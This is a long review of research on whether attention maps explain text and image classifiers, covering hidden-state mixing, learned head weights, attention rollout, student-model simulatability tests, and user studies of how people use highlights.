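Tying made the weights matter much more but lowered F1 by about one point on the two film-review datasets, SST and IMDB. Predicting hidden words also helped here, but when the scores were computed differently, using dot products, it slightly reduced the loss on both datasets.

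Concatenation failed on film reviews. Although it preserves the word completely, shuffling did no more damage than in the unchanged model. The residual connection gave similar results, even though it roughly doubled a measure of the information that hidden states share with their input words on IMDB. Keeping a word such as "good" in the hidden state isn't enough if the state also contains information from another word, such as "not".

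Tutek and Šnajder also passed each hidden state through the final layer by itself, as if it had all the attention. In an example from the unchanged model, the hidden states at most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. That explains why moving the weights changed so little. Tying brought the probabilities for neutral words closer to 0.5, which favours neither label. The average probability over all words fell from 0.712 to 0.586 on SST and from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News.

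The benefit may not last in deeper networks. With three BiLSTM layers instead of one, the tied model's loss from shuffling on IMDB fell from 43.3 to about 21 points, although the loss rose for the model that predicted hidden words. Tutek and Šnajder called these results far from conclusive. They also warned that their methods are not foolproof and that most of the datasets have no human markings of the relevant words.

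*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* makes the hidden states differ from one another instead of tying them to their words. It measures their similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\big(h_j, \bar h\big)$$

One new model, the Orthogonal LSTM, subtracts from each hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier hidden states. The other, the Diversity LSTM, is an ordinary LSTM trained with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, the penalty lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.49% to 88.54%. Accuracy fell more on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.07% to 58.19%.

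The Diversity LSTM's attention maps looked more sensible than the ordinary model's. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the text but received 28.6% of the ordinary model's attention, compared with 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose on most datasets, for example from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

Fifteen computer science graduates compared maps from the two models and judged which explained the prediction better. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's maps for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews and 62.2% of the SNLI pairs. This supports the plausibility of those maps, although the judges were not lay readers.

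Neither remedy guarantees that each hidden state matches its word. Hidden states can differ greatly from one another while the one at "good" still contains information from "not". Neither study tested sparse attention, so they do not show whether a sparse map becomes trustworthy once the hidden states are closer to their words.

### How sparse words can inform a reader and misrepresent the model

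Meister and colleagues' doubts are compatible with the high communication success rates that Treviso and Martins had found a year earlier. Suppose a film review contains the word "dull" and ends with the rating 2/10, and that the hidden state at "dull" is

$$h_{\text{dull}} = -x_{\text{dull}} + 3r$$

where $r$ is −1 for a low rating and 1 for a high one. Sparse attention puts all its weight on this position. The hidden state is −4, the classifier labels the review negative, and the map shows one word, "dull". A reader who sees that word will guess "negative", and the test will count a success.

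But "dull" made almost no difference. Replacing it with a neutral word leaves the hidden state at that position at −3 and the label unchanged. Changing the rating to 9/10 instead raises the hidden state to 2 and flips the label to "positive", but the map still shows "dull". Someone who had concluded from the map that this classifier responds to words of criticism would predict the wrong label for the edited review.

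The reader's first guess succeeds because the words in a review tend to point to the same label. A negative review usually contains several negative words and perhaps a low rating, so almost any of them suggests the right label, even one that the classifier barely used. Mixing makes it more likely that the shaded word is one the classifier barely used, because the hidden state at that word can carry evidence from the whole review. Less often, as in "Not a good film", the shaded word doesn't match the label, and the reader has a chance to notice that something is missing.

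## An attention explainer trained to teach a student model

Most of the classifiers in these experiments had one set of attention weights, so there was only one map to show. A large transformer has dozens or hundreds of heads, so someone has to choose among them or combine them. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) gave every head a weight and trained those weights to make the resulting maps as useful as possible to a second model that was learning to imitate the first. The team included Treviso and Martins, and Danish Pruthi, whose group had criticised their word-cloud test.

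### Ways to combine many heads

The simplest method is to average all the attention heads. Fernandes and colleagues used a film-review classifier with 48 heads and a translation-rating model with 144. If only three of 48 heads give high weight to words that matter to the output, the average mostly reflects the other 45. Averaging only the last layer's heads includes fewer of them, but assumes the useful ones are in that layer.

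*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used the spread of a translation system's attention to estimate how good its translations were. The best single attention head gave significantly better estimates than averages across heads and layers, but finding it required translations that people had already rated.

Averages and single heads also share the problem of "not a good film", because the upper layers of a transformer compute attention over hidden states that already mix several words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input words. For each layer $l$, rollout averages the heads into one matrix $W_l$, whose rows show how much each position draws on every other. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because each layer of a transformer adds its input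 to its output, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L\,A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer transformer processes "not good". In the first layer, the position of "good" puts a weight of 0.8 on "not" and 0.2 on itself. In the second, it puts all its weight on itself, so a map of that layer would shade only "good". Rollout changes the first layer's weights to 0.4 for "not" and 0.6 for "good". The second layer leaves these unchanged, so the final map shades both words.

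Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared rollout and the top layer's own attention weights with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the top layer's weights and 0.71 for rollout. The gain almost disappeared with DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, on a sentiment task, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the top layer's weights and 0.13 for rollout.

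They warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats it as a description of what attention passes along, not of how the hidden states change. In its usual form, rollout also averages the heads within each layer, so it doesn't determine which heads should count. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses gradients and relevance scores to combine the heads differently for each label.

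Head weights can also be learned through training. The translation-rating system in *CometKiwi* (2022) learned them as part of its ordinary task, and its developers used them to find promising heads for languages without labelled examples. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a converter from attention patterns to word importance, using words that people have marked. Fernandes and colleagues used a student model's success as the training signal, without any human markings.

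### Taking the explanations away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues had designed the underlying test. A teacher, the model that needs explaining, labels a set of texts. A student, which is a separate model, learns to predict those labels, and an explanation method marks some words in each training text to help it. The student then labels new texts without any markings. The explanations are useful if this student agrees with the teacher more often than a student that trained without them:

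$$\text{benefit} = A(\text{student trained with explanations}) - A(\text{student trained without})$$

Here $A$ is the share of new texts on which student and teacher agree. Pruthi and colleagues compare the student to an applicant who studies past applications to a graduate school along with the committee's decisions. The committee's comments are useful if they help the applicant predict later decisions. A comment that the school received too many applications would not help.

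A message that only encodes the label doesn't help the student, which already has the label during training and receives no message during the test. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with their code that signals the label through the position of the marked words. The student, a pretrained transformer called BERT, learned from 1,000 film reviews, and training pushed its attention towards the marked words. It agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations, 82.8% with the code and 93.9% with the teacher's attention.

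The protection is good but not perfect. When a BiLSTM student trained on 4,000 reviews had to predict which words were marked, its score rose from 71.1% to 77.4% with the same code and to 75.8% with random words. Neither gain was statistically significant, but marking words can change a student's training for reasons unrelated to any information the words carry about the teacher. Attention gave 78.1% in that setting. It ranked first or close to first for every kind of student, including the BiLSTM, which had no attention of its own.

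### Training the explainer through the student

Fernandes and colleagues turned this test into a training goal. The student $S$, with parameters $\theta$, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(S_\theta(x),\, T(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(E_S(x),\, E_\phi(x)\big)$$

The first term is small when the student's output for a text $x$ is close to the output of the teacher $T$. The second is small when the student's own attention map, $E_S$, is close to the map $E_\phi$ that the explainer makes from the teacher's heads. The number β sets how much the maps count, and $\phi$ contains one adjustable number for each of the teacher's heads. (The student learns weights for its own heads too, which are part of θ here.) Choosing φ is then a problem with two levels:

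$$\theta^*(\phi) = \underset{\theta}{\text{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}\big], \qquad \phi^* = \underset{\phi}{\text{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{held out}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),\, T(x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner level trains a student with the current maps. The outer level measures that student's errors on other texts, where it has no maps, and adjusts the head weights towards values that would have produced a better student. The second formula has no term for explanations, so the head weights affect it only through what the student learned.

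Solving this exactly would mean training a new student for every candidate set of head weights. Fernandes and colleagues instead alternated small updates to the student and the head weights. After each student update, they calculated how a slight change in each head weight would affect the result of one more update, then adjusted the head weights to reduce the student's errors. The teacher never changed, so the method can explain an existing model.

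To make a map, the explainer first computes $s^h_j$, the average score that position $j$ receives from all positions in head $h$. It then mixes the heads and applies softmax across the words:

$$E_\phi(x) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h\, s^h\Big), \qquad \lambda = \text{sparsemax}(\phi)$$

Sparsemax sets the weights of many heads to exactly zero. For example, suppose a model has three heads with values of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2 in φ. Sparsemax turns these into weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0, while softmax would give 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Let the heads' scores for "superb", "slow" and the full stop be (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 6), so that the third head attends almost entirely to punctuation. The resulting maps are:

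| Part of the text | Sparsemax over heads | Softmax over heads |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| slow | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| full stop | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Dropping the third head removes most of the shading from the full stop. But every word still has some shading in both maps, because the last step across words is an ordinary softmax. The sparsity shortens the list of heads, which only a specialist would look at. A lay reader still sees every word shaded, though the darkest shading may be in better places.

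### How well the students imitated the teacher

The table gives the percentage of IMDB reviews on which the student agreed with the teacher. Each figure is the median of five students.

| Explanations during training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 |
| Gradient × input | 84.83 | 81.15 | 83.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.99 | 81.79 | 84.20 |
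| Attention, average of all heads | 83.00 | 85.72 | 90.08 |
| Attention, average of last layer | 80.91 | 83.15 | 91.47 |
| Attention, learned head weights | 91.48 | 92.56 | 92.84 |

With 500 reviews, the learned explainer raised agreement by almost ten points, while averaged attention raised it by about one. A student trained on 500 reviews with learned maps also did better than one trained on 2,000 reviews with averaged maps. The advantage shrank as students got more data, and with 2,000 reviews, attention from the last layer alone came within 1.4 points of the learned explainer.

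The comparison isn't quite even, because the learned explainer also used the teacher's outputs for the held-out texts and the fixed explainers did not. The paper's formulas use the same symbol for those texts and the final test set, which leaves unclear whether they are the same. Still, 48 head weights can store very little about individual reviews, so the extra information probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. The gradient methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because every student had to absorb its explanations by adjusting its attention.

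As in the word-cloud test, a student could score highly just by judging the reviews correctly. The teacher labelled 91% of the students' test reviews correctly, so a student that made no mistakes would have agreed with it on 91% of them, close to the 91.48% agreement for the learned explainer with 500 reviews. The student that reached 92.84% must have shared the teacher's mistakes on at least about two reviews in every hundred. Beyond that, we can't tell from the overall figures whether a student learned how this classifier works or where film reviews express opinions.

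The gains were smaller on the other two tasks. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories, agreement with 2,250 training images was 81.16% without explanations, 82.53% with averaged attention and 83.09% with learned weights. The last task was to predict a quality score for a translation, so Fernandes and colleagues measured the correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's. With 8,400 examples, the correlation was 0.789 without explanations and 0.856 with the learned explainer, but a simple gradient method reached 0.864.

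### Did choosing few heads help?

On the translation task, Fernandes and colleagues also replaced sparsemax with other ways of normalising the head weights. With 4,200 examples, the correlation without explanations was 0.772.

| Function over head weights | Averaged attention | Learned explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.819 | 0.863 |
| Softmax | 0.735 | 0.744 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.715 | 0.716 |
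| None | 0.778 | 0.800 |

Maps from softmax head weights left the student worse off than no maps at all, but only part of the gap between 0.863 and 0.744 seems to come from sparse selection of the teacher's heads. The middle column shows a similar gap, even though the teacher's map there is a plain average of its heads. The function must have made that difference through the student, which learns weights for its own heads. This seems to account for roughly 0.08 of the 0.12 gap. Sparsity can't be the whole reason either, because 1.5-entmax also produces zeros and had the worst results.

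Sparsemax left a small set of heads in use, and those heads usually matched human markings better than the discarded ones. Their location depended on the task. Photographs and translations showed opposite patterns, so no fixed rule such as "use the last layer" would have found them in both.

### Do the maps look right to people?

Fernandes and colleagues compared the film-review maps with words that people had marked as reasons for a review's sentiment. They measured agreement with the AUC, which here is the chance that a marked word has a higher score than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The learned explainer had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for averaged attention, 0.61 for the last layer and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. The best single head reached 0.75, but finding it required the human markings. The learned explainer came close without them, which makes it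 more practical.

They concluded that success in teaching a student is a good proxy for plausibility. The results for their fixed explainers fit this conclusion less well. With 2,000 reviews, last-layer attention taught students better than averaged attention did, although its maps looked less like the human markings. With 500 reviews, gradient × input also taught better than averaged attention, yet its AUC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so a map can evidently help a model learn without resembling what a person would mark.

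Three volunteers, all graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, ranked four maps of each photograph by how well they matched the way the volunteers themselves would explain a similar decision. The maps were unnamed and in random order, which reduces the risk of favouritism. The learned explainer came first, averaged attention second, and the two gradient methods shared the last places. Because the volunteers compared the maps with their own reasoning, they could rank a map first for covering a butterfly even if the model had recognised the butterfly by the flower underneath it.

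### Human students

The teaching results suggest that the maps contain usable information about the teacher, or at least about its task, but people may not be able to use it. A model student adjusts its attention numerically over hundreds or thousands of texts, while a person looks at a few dozen and forgets some of them. When Pruthi and colleagues gave their own test to crowdworkers, attention highlights did no better than random ones, although attention had been the best method for teaching model students. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites this contrast as a sign that the automatic test does not reproduce a study with people.

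Language models used as readers differ in how much explanations help them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) explained a language model's answers by quoting the most influential sentence in the source passage. A second language model that read these explanations exactly predicted 10 to 17 percentage points more of the answers to new questions. Student models trained on the explanations did not reliably show the same gains, and only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently in both tests. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models acting as readers mostly solved the task themselves and changed few answers when they received explanations.

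In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave human students a much better chance to learn. Their 173 crowdworkers studied models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time, so their own judgment helped little. They could edit each review and watch the model's answer change, so they saw its output for an average of about 225 texts. Highlights appeared in practice rounds but not test rounds. Participants correctly predicted BERT's label 57.1% of the time without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with Integrated Gradients.

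Arora and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT and used it to list the words that BERT generally associated with each label. The list didn't improve these predictions either, but it did help people reverse BERT's labels. They did so for 31.6% of the reviews in test rounds, compared with 12.4% for people who had received no explanations. For these readers, the list was more useful than highlights on individual texts.

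Highlights can teach people to predict a model's answers when the same obvious clue keeps appearing. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested 1,150 crowdworkers, again showing explanations only during learning. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. After 15 training images, people predicted its answer 62.9% of the time without highlights and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark image regions. Highlights also helped with a leaf classifier. None of the six methods helped with a classifier that often confused two species of fox, perhaps because a mark on a fox's ear shows where to look but not which feature of the ear matters. A method's faithfulness score did not predict whether it helped people.

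By analogy, a lay reader might quickly learn that a film-review classifier relies on ratings if "8/10" were shaded dark in review after review. Scattered words of praise would be harder to turn into a rule. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) found no overall benefit from showing people example reviews with explanations, possibly because they could already do the task unaided.

None of these studies gave human students attention maps with learned head weights. One experiment suggests that better maps alone might not be enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how correct the highlights were. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, with the highlights visible throughout. Even when the highlights were completely correct, only some participants predicted well above chance,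 and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

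## Experiments in which people used attention maps to answer or predict

In many of the tests with human students, the highlights disappeared before the questions began. People using a product with an attention map can normally see the map while deciding something, such as whether to accept a label. Participants in several experiments could also see the map while they worked, but their tasks differed.

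Suppose a classifier labels an enthusiastic film review negative because the reviewer mentions giving the trailer 2/10. A researcher could ask a participant to give the correct label (positive), name the classifier's label (negative), judge whether the classifier got this review right (it didn't), or say how helpful the shading was. A map that shades only "2/10" would help someone name the classifier's label and might help someone spot the mistake, but it could mislead a person who wants to know what the reviewer thought. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "utility" for how well an explanation helps a user reach a goal, and distinguishes it from faithfulness and plausibility. A map's utility can range from high to none depending on the goal.

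### Labelling texts with highlights in view

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, tested whether attention highlights help people label texts quickly and correctly. They took the highlights from DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers. It adds an artificial token called CLS, short for "classification", to the start of each text, and their classifiers predicted the label from the final hidden state at that token. They therefore used only the weights that CLS gives to the words in the last layer, averaged over the heads:

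$$s_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} p^{(h)}_{\text{CLS},\,i}$$

Here $p^{(h)}_{\text{CLS},\,i}$ is the weight that CLS gives to word $i$ in head $h$, and $H$ is the number of heads. If one of two heads gave "dreadful" a weight of 0.5 and the other gave it 0.1, the word's score would be the average, 0.3. Bhan and colleagues call this method CLS-A.

CLS-A reasonably leaves out the last layer's weights between ordinary words, since they can't affect the label. But it is an incomplete account of the decision. By the last layer, the hidden state at "good" may already contain information from "not", and the hidden state at CLS already contains information gathered in the five lower layers.

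The participants were 100 employees of a data science consulting firm, so many of them were probably not lay readers. Fifty judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Two groups of 25 judged a film's genre, one choosing between horror and comedy and the other between action and drama. Each person labelled 100 texts with words shaded in blue. For each text, the software chose at random among CLS-A, LIME, SHAP (which averages a word's effect over many combinations of words) and random shading. (The paper is inconsistent about some details. A later passage doubles the number of participants, and a later heading swaps the two genre tasks. The figures here follow its description of the method.)

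| Shading | Reviews: seconds | Reviews: correct (%) | Horror or comedy: seconds | Horror or comedy: correct (%) | Action or drama: seconds | Action or drama: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS-A | 10.52 | 96.1 | 9.13 | 80.9 | 10.85 | 85.9 |
| LIME | 10.83 | 96.4 | 8.72 | 79.1 | 11.25 | 84.9 |
| SHAP | 10.74 | 95.4 | 8.74 | 80.4 | 11.66 | 80.0 |
| Random | 11.21 | 95.2 | 8.79 | 79.9 | 12.28 | 83.0 |

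With CLS-A, people answered about 6% faster than with random shading on the film reviews and about 12% faster on action and drama, and both differences were statistically significant. On horror and comedy, people were slowest on average with CLS-A, but no method differed significantly from random shading. Bhan and colleagues also write that CLS-A significantly improved accuracy, but their significance tests cover only response times. On the film reviews, the gain in accuracy was 0.9 points, or about 11 of the roughly 1,250 answers people gave with each kind of shading.

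Nobody in this experiment saw plain text. Random shading may slow readers down by drawing their eyes to irrelevant words, so attention highlights could work better than random shading without being better than no highlights.

The experiment also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always the same as the classifier's. This makes the results for the genre tasks look weak in one respect, because a participant who could read the classifier's answer from the shading would always have been right, but people were right in only 79% to 86% of cases.

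In two of the three tasks, people also answered faster when the classifier was more certain. Bhan and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier's certainty is linked to the quality of the explanation. A simpler interpretation is that clearly written texts are easier for both the classifier and the person. The researchers' calculation pooled all the kinds of shading, including random shading, which doesn't explain the classifier's decision.

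### Predicting a model's answers and errors

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked people about the model instead of the task. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Their model, which they introduced to participants as "Vicki", chose from 1,000 possible answers and computed attention over the photograph and the words of the question.

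They recruited 280 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 photographs. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 photographs were for practice and the last 50 were the test. During practice, some workers were told immediately after each prediction what the model had done.

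| Who predicted | Whether the model is right (%) | The model's exact answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule: always the most common response | 58.29 | 13.4 |
| People without feedback | 62.66 | 21.27 |
| People with feedback | 75.75 | 51.11 |

(A rule that gave the model's most common answer to each particular question would have been right 31.43% of the time, which is better than people without feedback but much worse than people with it.)

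The researchers then added one of three displays: the model's attention map over the photograph and the question, a map made with Grad-CAM (the gradient method that Colin and colleagues also tested), or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. Some workers saw a display throughout, some only in practice, along with the feedback, and some only in the test, having received no feedback. None of the displays made a statistically significant difference in any of these arrangements. Because each worker could do only one task and there were many arrangements to compare, the groups were fairly small. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit, though it was large enough to detect the benefit of feedback.

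The model's habits may explain why feedback helped people predict its answers and attention maps did not. It often answered questions about colour with the most prominent colour in the photograph, even if the object in question was missing. Asked about the colour of the grass, it answered "blue" for several photographs that contained no grass. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the weather. A person can learn such rules by watching a few dozen answers. An attention map marks a place in the photograph but doesn't show the rule. One worker who had seen the maps commented that looking at the right spot did not mean Vicki, the model, would guess correctly. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

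The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A small neural network that predicted the model's failures from the question and ordinary image features was right 65% of the time, and 73.14% when the researchers replaced the image features with Grad-CAM maps. This resembles the contrast between student models and human students. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not report the same test for attention maps.

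*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reported a more encouraging result. People saw a photograph, a question and some explanations, then predicted whether the system would answer correctly. The explanations improved their predictions when the system was wrong. One explanation was an interactive form of attention called "active attention", but the study combined several kinds of explanation, so we can't attribute the improvement to attention alone. Better detection of errors is also less valuable if people start to distrust correct answers, since someone who always predicted failure would detect every error.

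### Editing a text to change the output

Predicting an output is a demanding test because a person may know that a word matters without knowing how it combines with all the others. Arora and colleagues added a task that requires less knowledge of how words combine. After guessing whether a model had labelled a hotel review genuine or fake, participants had three minutes to edit the review so that the label changed, while preserving the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add a complaint about the staff.

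For BERT, Arora and colleagues tested LIME, Integrated Gradients and word weights from the simple linear model they had trained to imitate it. They did not test attention as an explanation. One group also received the linear model's list of words for each label. The table shows the share of reviews whose label people managed to reverse, first in practice rounds with the explanations and then in test rounds without them.

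| Explanation of BERT | Reversed in practice (%) | Reversed in test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Word weights from the linear model | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| Word weights and list of words | 40.6 | 31.6 |

Integrated Gradients helped people only while they could see the highlights. That is acceptable for a product that always displays them, but it means people used the highlights without learning much about the model.

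Highlighting influenced which words people edited, whether or not it helped them. If participants had ignored the shading, about 20% of their edits would have fallen on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. With LIME, 67.2% of people's first substitutions fell on those words, but these people reversed no more labels than people without an explanation. Attention maps use the same kind of shading and may well influence people in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

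Arora and colleagues ran another version with a linear classifier in place of BERT. Highlights based on such a classifier's word weights show its calculation exactly. People who saw these highlights reversed the label in 36.7% of practice rounds, compared with 8.2% for people who didn't. In the test rounds, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. People predicted the label correctly 54.5% of the time with the highlights and 53.1% without, both close to guessing. Even a completely faithful explanation did not make this simple model predictable, so the mixing of words in hidden states can't be the only reason people struggle with attention maps.

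### How people rate attention highlights

Asking people for their opinion of a display is much easier than testing what they can do with it. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked for the opinions of five medical experts who sorted 1,000 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer called XLNet suggested a type for each article, and the interface showed the model's attention weights on the article's abstract. Like Bhan and colleagues, they averaged the weights across the heads of the last layer. Nothing suggests that the experts had training in machine learning, so they may have been lay readers for the purposes of this report.

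The model was very accurate, with an average F1 of 0.97. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's stated probability were, each from 1 to 5. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. The highlights scored much lower, and their ratings depended on how the interface displayed the weights. For systematic reviews, the highlights averaged 2.58 when a darker background marked a larger weight and 1.75 when a longer bar under the word did. For randomised trials, the averages were 2.34 and 1.62. The experts liked the bars least, even though people judge lengths more precisely than shades and the bars should therefore have conveyed the weights more accurately.

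Carvallo and colleagues also included plain abstracts, which Bhan and colleagues' experiment lacked, and asked the experts about workload on a standard questionnaire. The experts reported less mental demand with a shaded background than with plain text (37.2 compared with 46.1), but slightly more frustration (30.3 compared with 27.8). With bars, frustration rose to 49.4. Answers varied widely and came from only five people, so only the dislike of bars seems reasonably secure. The study doesn't report how many articles the experts sorted correctly under each condition, and their opinions of the highlights may not match how well they worked with them.

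Readers can also rate an explanation highly because it agrees with them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers of fake reviews, as Arora and colleagues had. They interviewed ten people about the cues they use to judge whether a review is credible, then instructed a language model to write explanations that refer to those cues. In an online study, 166 people compared these explanations with word highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the input words. They rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction and trust.

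That result is useful to a designer who wants explanations that people will read. But an explanation built around people's ideas about fake reviews will sound sensible to them even if the classifier uses different clues. Since people are bad at spotting fake reviews, their ideas are a poor guide to how a much more accurate classifier works. Naveed and colleagues measured how people perceived the explanations, and higher trust is a benefit only if the explanation is accurate.

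### Learning how transformers work

Some displays of attention are instead meant to teach people about transformers in general. Transformer Explainer is a website that runs GPT-2, an older language model, in the visitor's browser. Visitors type their own text, follow it through the layers, look at the attention weights of individual heads and see the probabilities for the next word. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 490,000 users.

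In an early test, 145 people tried both the website and a blog post, and 74% preferred the website. This shows that people enjoy an interactive display more than a static one, but not that they learn more from it. The result also has nothing to do with why a model gave a particular output.

Cho and colleagues then added guided lessons and tested learning directly. They gave 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI the website, a blog post or a video series, then a seven-question quiz. Website users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. On the questions about attention, their advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as website users did, despite their lower scores. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding.

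The seven quiz questions included what queries, keys and values do and why a transformer has several heads. Someone could answer them all correctly without knowing why a classifier labelled a particular film review negative.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining individual outputs more closely. It lets people copy a hidden state from one prompt into another and see whether the model's next word changes. For instance, when a user copies a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model completes the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome". This directly tests what the model used, which attention maps don't do.

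Sixty-one people without a background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer and then answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66, a difference that could be due to chance. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, but the average ratings did not reflect the gap in scores between the tools. The quiz covered general facts that both tools could teach, so it did not measure whether PatchLens helps people explain a particular output.

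### What people use when they check an AI's verdict

People deciding whether an answer is right may not want an explanation of the model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model classified each claim as true or false and gave a level of certainty. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the model had used for each verdict.

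Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. A pilot with five people showed that this question could measure the wrong thing, because people often just read the documents and ignored the AI. In the main experiment, participants instead chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which required them to judge the AI as well as the claim.

One group saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw written reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty score. After each decision, participants marked what they had relied on:

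| Information | Share of decisions that relied on it (%) |
|---|---|
| Documents | 67.8 |
| AI's explanation | 51.8 |
| AI's verdict | 41.1 |
| AI's stated certainty | 31.0 |
| Own knowledge | 20.3 |

People accepted 73.44% of the correct verdicts and 35.70% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they accepted a verdict. They made good decisions, accepting a correct verdict or declining a wrong one, about 70% of the time with reasons for the certainty, 68% with reasons for the verdict and 69% with neither. Here too, people rated the written explanations as more helpful than the bare verdict, even though they decided about equally well without them.

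People read less when they saw a written explanation. Among those who saw none, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the AI more also tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the documents, although these correlations were modest. The reduced checking did no visible harm in this experiment, perhaps because almost everyone still opened some of the documents. Warren and colleagues put the documents one click away on the same page, whereas earlier studies had found that only 10% to 28% of people follow links to outside sources.

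Warren and colleagues tested written explanations, so their results apply to attention maps only by analogy. If people mainly want to check a claim against a source, shading could save them time by marking the sentence in a long document that settles the claim. Readers could confirm that the sentence settles it by reading it, so the shading would not need to show accurately what the model relied on.

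### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) measured how often papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. They searched Scopus, a large database of research, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 had carried out such a test, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

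The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" near words such as "evaluation", "experiment", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched, and Suh and colleagues did not check the roughly 18,000 papers that failed to match. They acknowledge that the search may be imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users, still a minority.

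The existing tests are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

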